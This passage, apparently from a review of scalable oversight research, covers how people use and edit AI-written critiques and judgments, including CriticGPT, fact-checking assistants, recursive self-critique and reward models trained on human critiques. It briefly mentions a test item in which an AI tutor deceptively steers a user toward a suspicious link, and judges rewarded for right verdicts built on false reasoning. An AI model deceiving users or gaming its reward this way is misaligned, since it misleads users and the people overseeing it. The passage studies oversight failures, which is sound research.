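Newer models show related gaps. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 50 judge models on pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier, trained on human labels using the judges' internal activations, matched the labels 84.6% of the time. Much of this came from superficial cues, since always picking the shorter answer would score 79.9% on these pairs. The classifier still reached 68.6% after the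 influence of length and other measured surface features was removed. The gap between classifier and verdicts nearly vanished on a benchmark where length did not predict the human labels. These results also concern verdicts, not written critiques.

Written solutions to mathematics problems are a closer parallel to critiques. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a classifier on a small model's internal states. Given a randomly chosen wrong solution and a randomly chosen right one, the classifier rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones, so a reader would have had little warning of the errors. The classifier was much weaker on some other models, and using its signal to steer or revise the reasoning barely improved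 accuracy.

Conversely, a critique can point to the right place while the judgment is wrong. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), 15 models judged pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. When a model said both notes contained an error, it had cited the faulty sentence in the bad note 70% of the time on average. In 38% of these pairs, it cited the relevant sentence in both notes, even though that sentence was correct in one of them. A model may therefore quote the right sentence without understanding what is wrong with it.

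An editor can easily fix an omission in a critique, but omissions are harder to notice than false claims. If the judge in the influenza example writes only about tone and layout, every sentence may be true, and rewording them won't add the missing fact. The editor has to read the answer to find it, which is the work the critique was supposed to save.

In one published sample, a rater assisted by model-written critiques missed the flaw in a misleading summary. The summary's writer had removed the statement that a division of the Isle of Man Treasury has almost 50 responsibilities, leaving a short list that looked complete. The assisted rater copied a critique about whether the customs division's work belonged in the summary, added that this information should be removed, and never mentioned the missing responsibilities. The unassisted rater missed them too. The sample lists only the critique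 that the assisted rater used, so another critique may have covered the omission.

Raters could at least use a model's predicted probability of a flaw to decide when to look further. If the probability is high but the model's critiques contain only trivial complaints, the interface could prompt the rater to check the answer against the source. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the signal they recovered from judges' activations could flag verdicts likely to be wrong. The rater would still have to work out what the mistake was.

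## Editing model-written code reviews

In the summary experiment, raters picked suggestions to copy into an empty list. McAleese and colleagues instead gave raters a code review already filled in with a critique from a model, CriticGPT, and the raters corrected it. The raters were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family and is several generations old, so its error rates are less relevant to current systems than the way people edited its drafts.

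### Planting a bug, then grading the critics

Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written for a real request, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in someone else's work. In one example, the user wants a function that makes a list of n empty lists. The original code creates each one separately. The altered code, `[[]] * n`, creates a single list and refers to it n times, so adding an item to one adds it to all. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors were supposed to run an existing critic three times and check that it missed the bug at least once.

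A critique is much easier to judge when the reader already knows what the bug is. Otherwise, someone comparing two critiques has to work out whether each complaint is true and whether both miss a worse problem. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary low-rated answer was better. They agreed more often when they had a description of a planted bug, and especially often on whether a critique mentioned it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, although GPT-4, rather than people, graded that test.

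A disadvantage of planted bugs is that, without the search step described below, CriticGPT left out many types of error that were rare among them. Planted bugs can also distort tests. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, found that artificial bugs concealed how often the reviewers missed real ones. McAleese and colleagues also used naturally occurring bugs that earlier raters had found in ChatGPT's answers. These were less severe and easier to spot, since a person had already caught each one.

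### Training CriticGPT

After planting a bug, the contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

A final step controls how many problems a critique raises. The program generates 28 candidate critiques, forcing the model to quote passages of code and comment on them, and picks the one with the highest score:

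score = R + c × n

Here R is the reward model's score, n is the number of quoted passages, and c is a number the developer sets. Suppose one candidate critique quotes two passages and has a reward of 1.0, and another quotes five and has a reward of 0.4. With c at 0.1, the first wins 1.2 to 0.9. With c at 0.3, the second wins 1.9 to 1.6. A developer who wants more thorough critiques can therefore raise c without retraining the critic.

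Saunders and colleagues had found that their model could detect flaws in summaries without describing them. McAleese and colleagues found many cases of the reverse in code, where critics described bugs that a classifier missed. They trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics caught the planted bug in about 54% of those cases. Selecting the classifier's worst cases favours the critics, but the result shows that a low predicted probability of a flaw does not justify skipping the critique.

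### What contractors changed

Contractors could run the code and consult manuals while reviewing. When assisted by CriticGPT, they started with its comments on the form and could keep, delete or reword each one, or add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often reworded them or added new ones. The paper charts the average number of each action per review but doesn't give the values.

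Contractors started from the model's entire review, whereas raters in the summary experiment started from an empty list. A contractor who did nothing would have submitted every comment the model wrote, so an unchanged comment may mean that the contractor checked it and agreed, or that they never checked it.

Contractors deleted more comments than they added, which probably explains why their edits made the reviews more accurate but not much more complete. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each review, judged whether it covered every clear and severe problem. Reviews by assisted contractors met this standard much more often than those by unassisted contractors, but no more often than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those by unassisted contractors.

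The paper presents these rates in charts as well, and gives exact figures only for overall preference on code with naturally occurring bugs. The published intervals are at 69% confidence, about one standard error on each side, so the last column shows them converted to the more usual 95%.

| Comparison | Win rate | Published 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone against unassisted contractors | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
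| Contractors with CriticGPT against unassisted contractors | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that another contractor preferred reviews by people assisted by CriticGPT over reviews by unassisted people in about 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. That is a clear improvement over working alone. But CriticGPT's unedited reviews did about as well against the unassisted reviews, so there is no sign in these figures that human editing made CriticGPT's reviews better overall. The benefit of editing appears only in the separate ratings for false and petty complaints.

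### Catching bugs and inventing them

A critique with more comments is more likely to name the real bug, but also to include an invented one. To see how editing helps, suppose each comment independently has a 20% chance of naming the real bug and a 25% chance of being invented. Suppose an editor then deletes half of the invented comments and mistakenly deletes a tenth of those that name the real bug.

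| Review (invented figures) | Names the bug | Contains an invented problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two comments, unedited | 36% | 44% |
| Four comments, unedited | 59% | 68% |
| Four comments, after editing | 55% | 41% |

Without an editor, the developer has to choose between the first two rows. The edited review is better than the short one on both measures, even though the editor found no new bugs. McAleese and colleagues observed this pattern on natural bugs. Changing c to make CriticGPT's critiques more complete also added spurious complaints, and the human-model teams achieved a better tradeoff than CriticGPT did at any value of c.

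They could not say which point on the curve is best for training a language model. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human judgments at each setting and train a model on each set, which was too expensive.

### Rechecking answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also used critiques to look for mistakes in existing ratings. They took a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code, and had CriticGPT criticise each one. If it flagged a problem, a contractor who could see the critique reviewed the answer. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

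The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had criticised, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers without that filter, so the figures don't show that critiques made raters four times as likely to find a fault. If CriticGPT had criticised 250 of 1,000 answers, contractors would have marked down 60, which is 6% of the whole set and no more than second raters found unaided. If it had criticised 500, they would have marked down 120, or 12%. The paper doesn't say how many it criticised. A fairer test would have a second group of raters check the same criticised answers without seeing the critiques.

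The two groups also answered different questions. One judged whether a particular complaint was serious, and the other rated the answer from scratch. No one independently checked which answers were faulty, so some of the 24% may be cases where a contractor believed a false complaint.

Despite these doubts, the filter is useful. In the first hypothetical case, people using the critiques would have found 60 suspect ratings after reading 250 answers instead of 1,000. Contractors found problems more often, and saw fewer invented ones, when they started with the critiques that the reward model scored highest. But the method can't find faults in answers that CriticGPT doesn't flag.

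### The time it takes to check a draft

Contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique. A participant in the film experiment could have reviewed 300 inferred preferences in that time, at ten seconds each. McAleese and colleagues don't give a separate time for pre-filled reviews, so their results don't show whether starting from a draft saved time.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did measure this. Twenty-nine developers reviewed small programs with planted problems, from logic errors to misleading documentation. They wrote 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a GPT-4 draft, and 24 starting from a draft that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote these last drafts themselves but told developers that they came from a model.

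| | No draft | GPT-4 draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft, mean | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Total time, mean | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Total time, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

With the complete draft, developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 when they wrote everything themselves. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as faulty, so the study doesn't prove that drafts slow people down. But it gives no evidence that they save time either. Even a flawless draft takes time to check, because the reviewer doesn't know that it is flawless.

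*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar drawback from a randomized trial at a company. Reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at the code when they could see a patch that a model had generated from their comments. Engineers said they felt responsible for checking the patch. The increase disappeared once the company hid the patches from reviewers by default but let them open one if they wanted.

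GPT-4's draft made the developers' reviews longer but did not help them find more of the planted problems. On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues it raised. The draft covered 42% of the planted problems, and the developers added few of the rest. They also concentrated on the lines the draft marked. Together, their reviews commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers without a draft. Two outside developers judged the extra issues GPT-4 raised to be less serious, on average, than the planted ones.

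Contractors with CriticGPT, by contrast, wrote more complete reviews than contractors without it. The quality of the drafts probably explains much of this difference. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors did, so keeping its comments improved their reviews. GPT-4, given only a general instruction to review the code, found no more of the planted problems than the developers did unaided. People rarely add what a draft leaves out, so the finished review tends to be about as complete as the draft.

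Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the model's comments only after they have finished their own. In the apartment experiment, asking for an independent judgment first also removed the harm caused by showing the weights. Reviewing in this order saves no time, but reviewers no longer look only at the places the model has marked.

### From better reviews to better training

A better review improves a language model only if it leads to a better rating and training on that rating improves the model. McAleese and colleagues tested the first step separately, using pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems. One solution in each pair passed a set of tests and the other failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running the code, and some of them saw critiques of both solutions. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy.

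The critic was an early version without the search step, and the problems were so hard that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve them. A single critique often missed the bug, so the result doesn't rule out that a stronger critic would help. But this is the second failed attempt, after the one with summaries, to show that model-written critiques help people compare answers.

McAleese and colleagues did not test the second step by training a model on the corrected ratings. They acknowledged that the ideal test would compare models trained with and without critique assistance, but considered it too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models.

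They also suggest that the assumption might fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce others. A bias that affects many ratings in the same direction can do more harm in training than scattered mistakes. In one published sample, CriticGPT criticizes a short encryption function for having no error handling for unusual inputs. If it made that criticism of most code and contractors usually kept it, a model trained on their ratings might learn to add unnecessary checks to simple functions.

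### Reviewers built on newer models

OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex, its coding model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical use. The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it was given these abilities. A better-informed critic can therefore improve on both measures, though any given critic still involves a trade-off between them.

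For a reviewer that people read, they deliberately accept some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. A comment is worth showing if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If checking takes thirty minutes, the threshold rises to 62.5%.

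Trębacz and colleagues favour the opposite balance for automated checks used to train a model, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there and no person has to read the false alarms. A human rater correcting critiques for a reward model falls between these cases, because the ratings will train a model but a person still has to check every comment.

Within OpenAI, programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The two studies cover different tools and count different things, since a programmer can respond to a comment without using the exact code it proposes. Neither the 52.7% nor the 16.6% measures how often the AI was right, because people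 can act on bad advice and ignore good advice.

More recent tests without human involvement show that the balance between missed bugs and false alarms still varies widely. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models accepted fewer plausible but wrong patches at a high effort setting than at a low one. The models in *RTLReviewBench* rarely missed a bug but often rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict, as generative reward models do, brought the largest improvement. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes some ways a model can end up rejecting correct code, such as inferring unstated requirements or treating style issues as errors.

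Someone editing such a critique would mainly need to delete false complaints, a kind of edit contractors made readily, but false complaints can be hard to recognise. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge whether a comment on unfamiliar code was correct. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own old code, then found after an hour's work that the model was right. If checking took an hour in the example above, it would only break even if the comment was certain to be correct.

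## What raters do when the model's critique or advice is wrong

A reviewer who can't tell whether a model's advice is correct may follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or ignore it when it is right (under-reliance). To measure these mistakes, researchers need to know which advice was wrong and how well people judge the same cases without it. Two recent studies meet both conditions, although neither involved correcting a reward model.

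### Checking facts with an assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to judge whether single sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, might say that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and their majority view counted as the truth. The raters came from Prolific and did not need fact-checking experience.

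Their assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. This output is much like the critique and verdict of a generative reward model, but it covers one sentence instead of two competing answers.

A program ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The most common verdict became the assistant's answer, and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict became its confidence. If 18 of 30 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", the assistant's answer was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

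The assistant was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and individual raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3%. Using the raters' votes for these sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

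A developer would most want human corrections on sentences like these 280, but they are also where the assistant's advice is most often wrong.

### Quotations without a verdict

In the next round, one group of raters worked alone and nine groups each saw a different combination of the assistant's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. One group saw a debate made up of two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

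The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for most of these displays. The paper reports unassisted accuracy as 69.3% in a chart caption but 67.3% in its statistical results. The table uses 67.3% because it fits the separate results for right and wrong advice.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
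| Search results | 68.7% (not significant) | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% (not significant) |
| Verdict and confidence | no significant change | significantly higher | significantly lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% (not significant) | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | no significant change | 84% | significantly lower |
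| Debate | 64.9% (not significant) | no significant change | no significant change |

Raters over-relied on the assistant when they saw its overall verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence score. On sentences that the assistant got wrong, raters who worked alone were right 61.5% of the time, while those who read its quotations, reasoning and verdicts were right only about 45% of the time.

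Under-reliance was worst with the debate and with search results alone. Raters given either one did no better than unassisted raters even when the assistant was right, and they may have ignored it. The debate display was twice as long as any other, and nobody had trained the assistant to argue both sides, so a shorter debate from an assistant trained for the task might be more useful.

Search results with quotations gave the best overall accuracy. This was the only display that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The assistant can reach a wrong verdict from good quotations, which may explain why accuracy didn't fall when it was wrong.

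In 100 low-confidence cases, the assistant would be right in about 60 and wrong in about 40. Adding its quotations, reasoning and verdicts would produce about nine more correct ratings in the cases where it is right and six or seven fewer in the cases where it is wrong. Adding only the search results and quotations would produce about five more correct ratings where it is right and one more where it is wrong.

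If raters responded in the same way to a more accurate assistant, showing them its reasoning and verdicts would become more useful than showing quotations alone once the assistant was right about 74% of the time. But once it was right more than about 76% of the time, its own verdict would be more accurate than the raters'. Showing raters the whole critique would therefore be the best choice only between those two points. Raters would probably respond differently to a different assistant, so the exact limits matter less than how close together they are.

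### Warnings, pay and practice

The raters over-relied on the assistant even though the display said that it could be misleading and that its verdicts could be incorrect. Some did so despite seeing a confidence score of 62% or less beside the verdict. A warning did help in the apartment experiment, but it named the particular feature that made the model's price suspect. A general warning on every sentence gives a rater no reason to doubt one sentence more than another.

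Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, unassisted raters were 67.1% accurate with the bonus, compared with about 61.5% without it. But raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus. Every display of the assistant's output also made raters slower than working alone.

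Practice made more difference. In a later round, unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer significantly improved it. Showing raters everything, including the confidence score, now reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Advice that does little harm to a beginner can therefore make a more skilled rater less accurate.

Practice may also have contributed to the study's best result. For low-confidence sentences, the researchers used votes from raters who saw quotations, and for the rest they used the assistant's verdicts. This gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using unassisted votes. But the unassisted votes came from the first round, while the assisted ones came from a later round open to people who had already taken part. When the researchers repeated both versions with practised raters, accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3%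 without.

Showing both sides worked somewhat better in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 192 people difficult questions and let them discuss the questions with GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy where the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage.

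In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Raters who have time and a search engine may therefore still miss mistakes, perhaps because they look for support for an answer they already expect to be right.

### Two suggested answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of questions, covering specialist knowledge, facts, long texts, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The model was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. To test assistance, the researchers took the questions on which the model was least confident and kept 122 of them for the final comparison.

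One group of participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Another group worked on smaller subtasks. The table shows how often individual answers were right, where "model right" means the model's main answer was correct.

| Condition | All 122 questions | Model right (46) | Model wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
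| Subtasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and only the first gain was significant. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

People often followed bad advice, but it seems to have done little harm. Unlike the raters who checked facts, they were no less accurate with wrong advice than with none. Most would have got these questions wrong anyway, and the second suggestion was sometimes right when the first was not. The gain in accuracy was about 12 points larger when the model was right, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 14 points, so the study gives only weak evidence that the suggestions helped more in those cases.

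Judging from the individual questions, people seemed more likely to check a suggestion when checking took little work. A suggestion about a long story could send readers back to the relevant passage, where they could confirm it quickly. On tedious questions, such as evaluating deeply nested logical expressions, checking took as much work as answering, and people tended to use the suggestion as a shortcut. Some also seemed to settle on the first suggestion and overlook the second, even when the second was correct. An editor reading a critique of a long answer must also decide whether to check it, so a critique that quotes the sentence it criticises should be easier to correct than one that only describes it.

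It was also hard to identify which questions needed a person. Across 952 test questions, sending some to people and leaving the rest to the model raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the questions about deception, the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so a developer who asked people to check only low-confidence judgments would miss many of those errors.

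### Answering smaller questions

The subtask method is meant to use people's knowledge without asking them to judge a whole answer. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, nearly nine on average, and answered each one with a confidence score. A person had to answer any subtask where its confidence was below 80%, which was about one in five. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

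Overall accuracy was poor. By majority vote, the subtask method got 29.5% of the 122 questions right, compared with 35.2% for unassisted people, 38.5% for people who saw two suggestions and 37.7% for the model alone.

It is also unclear whether the method hid the model's answers from participants. According to the paper's analysis of over-reliance, it did, but according to its description of the interface, each subtask showed the model's proposed answer. If participants saw these answers, the comparison with two suggestions doesn't test the effect of hiding advice.

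Much of the loss came from the 17 questions about deception, because the subtask method got them all wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a suspicious link while discussing gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about topics like weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On the other 105 questions, the published figures work out to 34% for subtasks, 32% for unassisted people and 30% for the model, which are too close to rank.

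The method's largest gain over unassisted people was on long stories, where it got 62.5% of 16 questions right and they got 37.5%. But the model alone also scored 62.5%, and it had answered nearly all of the subtasks itself, so human answers can't explain the gain. Human answers probably helped more on questions that people could answer by looking up several separate facts. On 20 such questions, the method got 55% right, compared with 45% for unassisted people and 30% for the model alone. On 12 graduate-level science questions, the method got one right and unassisted people got six. Most of these questions required several pieces of expert knowledge at once, and the model sometimes answered every subtask confidently but still reached the wrong conclusion.

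Answering subtasks resembles scoring separate attributes, because in both cases a person judges small parts and a program combines them. The study did not edit a reward model, so this comparison is an inference. It suggests that scoring attributes would work best when raters can judge each one independently, and that a missing attribute could do more damage than several wrong scores. If the subtasks for the influenza question covered only the length of treatment, the dose and the tone, raters could answer all of them correctly without considering whether antibiotics work against a virus.

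An attribute model uses the same attributes for every answer, so a developer can examine the list once and add what is missing, whereas the subtasks change with each question. It also combines its scores by a known formula, while GPT-5-mini could misuse correct subtask answers when combining them. The poor overall result for subtasks therefore reflects the risk of bad lists of parts more than how well people score attributes.

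### Arguing against a critique

A person who disagrees with a critique can write a rebuttal instead of editing it. In the influenza example, the critique calls answer B accurate, and the person replies that antibiotics do not act on viruses. The judge then reads the request, both answers, the critique and the rebuttal, and gives a new verdict. A rebuttal may take less work than rewriting a long critique, but the false claim stays in the text, and the judge has to decide whether the critique or the rebuttal is right.

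*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), which studies how language models respond when users contradict them, distinguishes several kinds of rebuttal. The most detailed gives a complete line of reasoning for another answer. Others give part of the reasoning, give only the answer, or identify the first point where the two arguments diverge. The shortest is "Are you sure?"

Correcting a judge with a note about antibiotics gives it a reason to change its verdict, whereas asking "Are you sure?" gives it no information about either answer. A judge that changes its verdict after that question is responding to being challenged, and might well have abandoned a correct verdict just as easily.

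Suppose a judge is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a rater objects to half of the 20 wrong verdicts and a fifth of the 80 right ones. That makes 10 good rebuttals and 16 bad ones. If the judge accepts every rebuttal, it corrects 10 verdicts and spoils 16, so its accuracy falls to 74%. If it accepts 90% of the good rebuttals and 20% of the bad ones, it corrects nine and spoils about three, so its accuracy rises to about 86%. A developer should therefore test rebuttals of both right and wrong verdicts, because a judge that accepts every rebuttal would get a perfect score on a test that used only wrong verdicts.

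A rebuttal can be useful even if its writer couldn't judge the whole answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports experiments in which a weaker language model's critiques could improve a stronger model's answers. The weaker model only had to suggest a helpful direction for revision, not solve the task. Reliable improvement depended heavily on the quality of the critiques, so the training method built on these results filters out the poor ones. A rater who knows one relevant fact about antibiotics may likewise be able to help a judge that knows more medicine overall, though these experiments used only models.

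### Judging a critique instead of an answer

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether judging a critique is easier than judging an answer. They reasoned that a critique of a long mathematical proof already identifies the steps that matter. If judging a critique is easier, and judging a critique of that critique is easier still, people might be able to supervise work they could not judge directly.

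The experiments had up to four levels. At the first, a person answered a multiple-choice question. At the second, someone read two answers, critiqued them and chose an answer. At the third, someone also read two critiques of those answers before choosing, and at the fourth, someone also read two critiques of the critiques. The 32 participants had university degrees, and most worked full-time labelling data. In the first five tests, people wrote everything. In the last four, participants judged material written by Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in two sizes, 7B and 72B.

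| Test | Answering | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Judging two critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1%, 18 min | 58.1%, 17 min | 60.9%, 16 min | 67.2%, 14 min |
| Mathematics | 66.3%, 15 min | 82.5%, 15 min | 90.6%, 15 min | 93.8%, 14 min |
| Chinese reading | 71.6%, 18 min | 78.7%, 14 min | 84.4%, 10 min | not tested |
| Reasoning about figures | 65.0%, 17 min | 75.0%, 16 min | 79.7%, 15 min | not tested |
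| Civil service exam | 69.7%, 16 min | 84.4%, 15 min | 85.9%, 13 min | not tested |
| Harder mathematics, 7B | 43.8%, 23 min | 53.1%, 23 min | 56.3%, 24 min | 54.7%, 17 min |
| Harder mathematics, 72B | 43.8%, 23 min | 68.8%, 25 min | 70.3%, 21 min | 65.6%, 23 min |
| Harder English, 7B | 34.4%, 22 min | 59.4%, 18 min | 67.2%, 18 min | 64.1%, 17 min |
| Harder English, 72B | 34.4%, 22 min | 67.2%, 17 min | 64.1%, 15 min | 71.9%, 17 min |

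With material written by people, accuracy rose at every level and the time usually fell. But those times include only the last person's work. Someone judging two critiques relies on two people who answered the question and two who criticised the answers. On the first mathematics test, the total is about 74 minutes of work per question instead of 15.

Wen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each level with majority votes that took a similar amount of work. Judging two critiques was more accurate than a vote among five separate answers on all five tests, by 2 to 9 points. But its advantage over a vote among people who had judged the answers directly was 0 to 4 points, and 4 points is fewer than three of the 64 questions in each test. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that reading other people's work helps, and much weaker evidence that critiques of that work help further.

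Critiques written by models gave less consistent results. People judged the model's critiques more accurately than its answers in three of four tests, by 1.6 to 7.8 points, but less accurately in the fourth, by 3.1 points. Accuracy was lower in three of the four tests when they judged critiques of those critiques. Changes in confidence did not always match changes in accuracy. On harder mathematics with the smaller model, people's average confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 when they judged critiques instead of answers, while their accuracy rose by only 3.1 points.

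In three of the four tests, people's answers were 5 to 9 points more accurate than the model's critiques, and in the fourth they were slightly less accurate, so people did not simply adopt the critiques' conclusions. But the researchers had left out questions the model always got right or always wrong. On the remaining questions, two critiques would often have reached different conclusions, which would have alerted the reader that at least one was mistaken.

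In tests with models as judges, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of two answers was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. The human results don't separate these cases, but a person who reads two critiques that make the same mistake has similarly little reason to look further. Disagreement is a useful warning only if it tends to occur when something is wrong. In the fact-checking debate, the program displayed opposing verdicts for every sentence, so raters couldn't use disagreement to tell which sentences needed more care.

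## Training reward models on human critiques

Training a reward model on a corrected critique can carry the correction over to other pairs of answers, if the model learns to write better critiques of answers nobody has checked. Several groups have tried this with human critiques of such pairs. Their methods differ mainly in how they turn a written critique into a number for training.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

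Most generative reward models learn from verdicts alone. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model judges the same pair several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that earned more than the group's average reward. If the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, training reinforces everything in a critique that ends in the right verdict, including its false claims.

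This causes little trouble in mathematics, where Wang and colleagues found that models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. But a judge choosing between two verdicts is right half the time when it guesses. If it finds the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of those correct verdicts will be due to luck.

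*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how often judges give the reasons that people give. It uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two answers and explained their choice. GPT-5 split each explanation into points and dropped the vague ones. The judge listed a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and another model matched them one to one with the human points. The score is the share of human points that matched one of the judge's reasons.

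The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower. One user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, each under 100 characters. People preferred answer B, partly because answer A never named the product and exceeded the limit. Both models also chose B, but o3 gave three of the four human reasons, while o3-mini gave none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and gave B credit for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", but didn't count the characters.

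A low match with human reasons may partly reflect valid reasons that the person didn't mention. But training on verdicts alone also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%, and this measure doesn't depend on which reasons the person listed. The match with human reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on a separate set of creative writing.

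The proposed remedy multiplies the verdict's reward, 0 or 1, by a score for the judge's reasons. The score is higher when the reasons that match a person's points come earlier in the judge's list. If the person gave four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

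With this reward, the larger of two judges scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and to style, it scored 87.1%, compared with 84.9%. The match between generated and human reasons rose by 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training critiques, but by only 1.4 points on unfamiliar material from creative writing.

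### Does the verdict depend on the critique?

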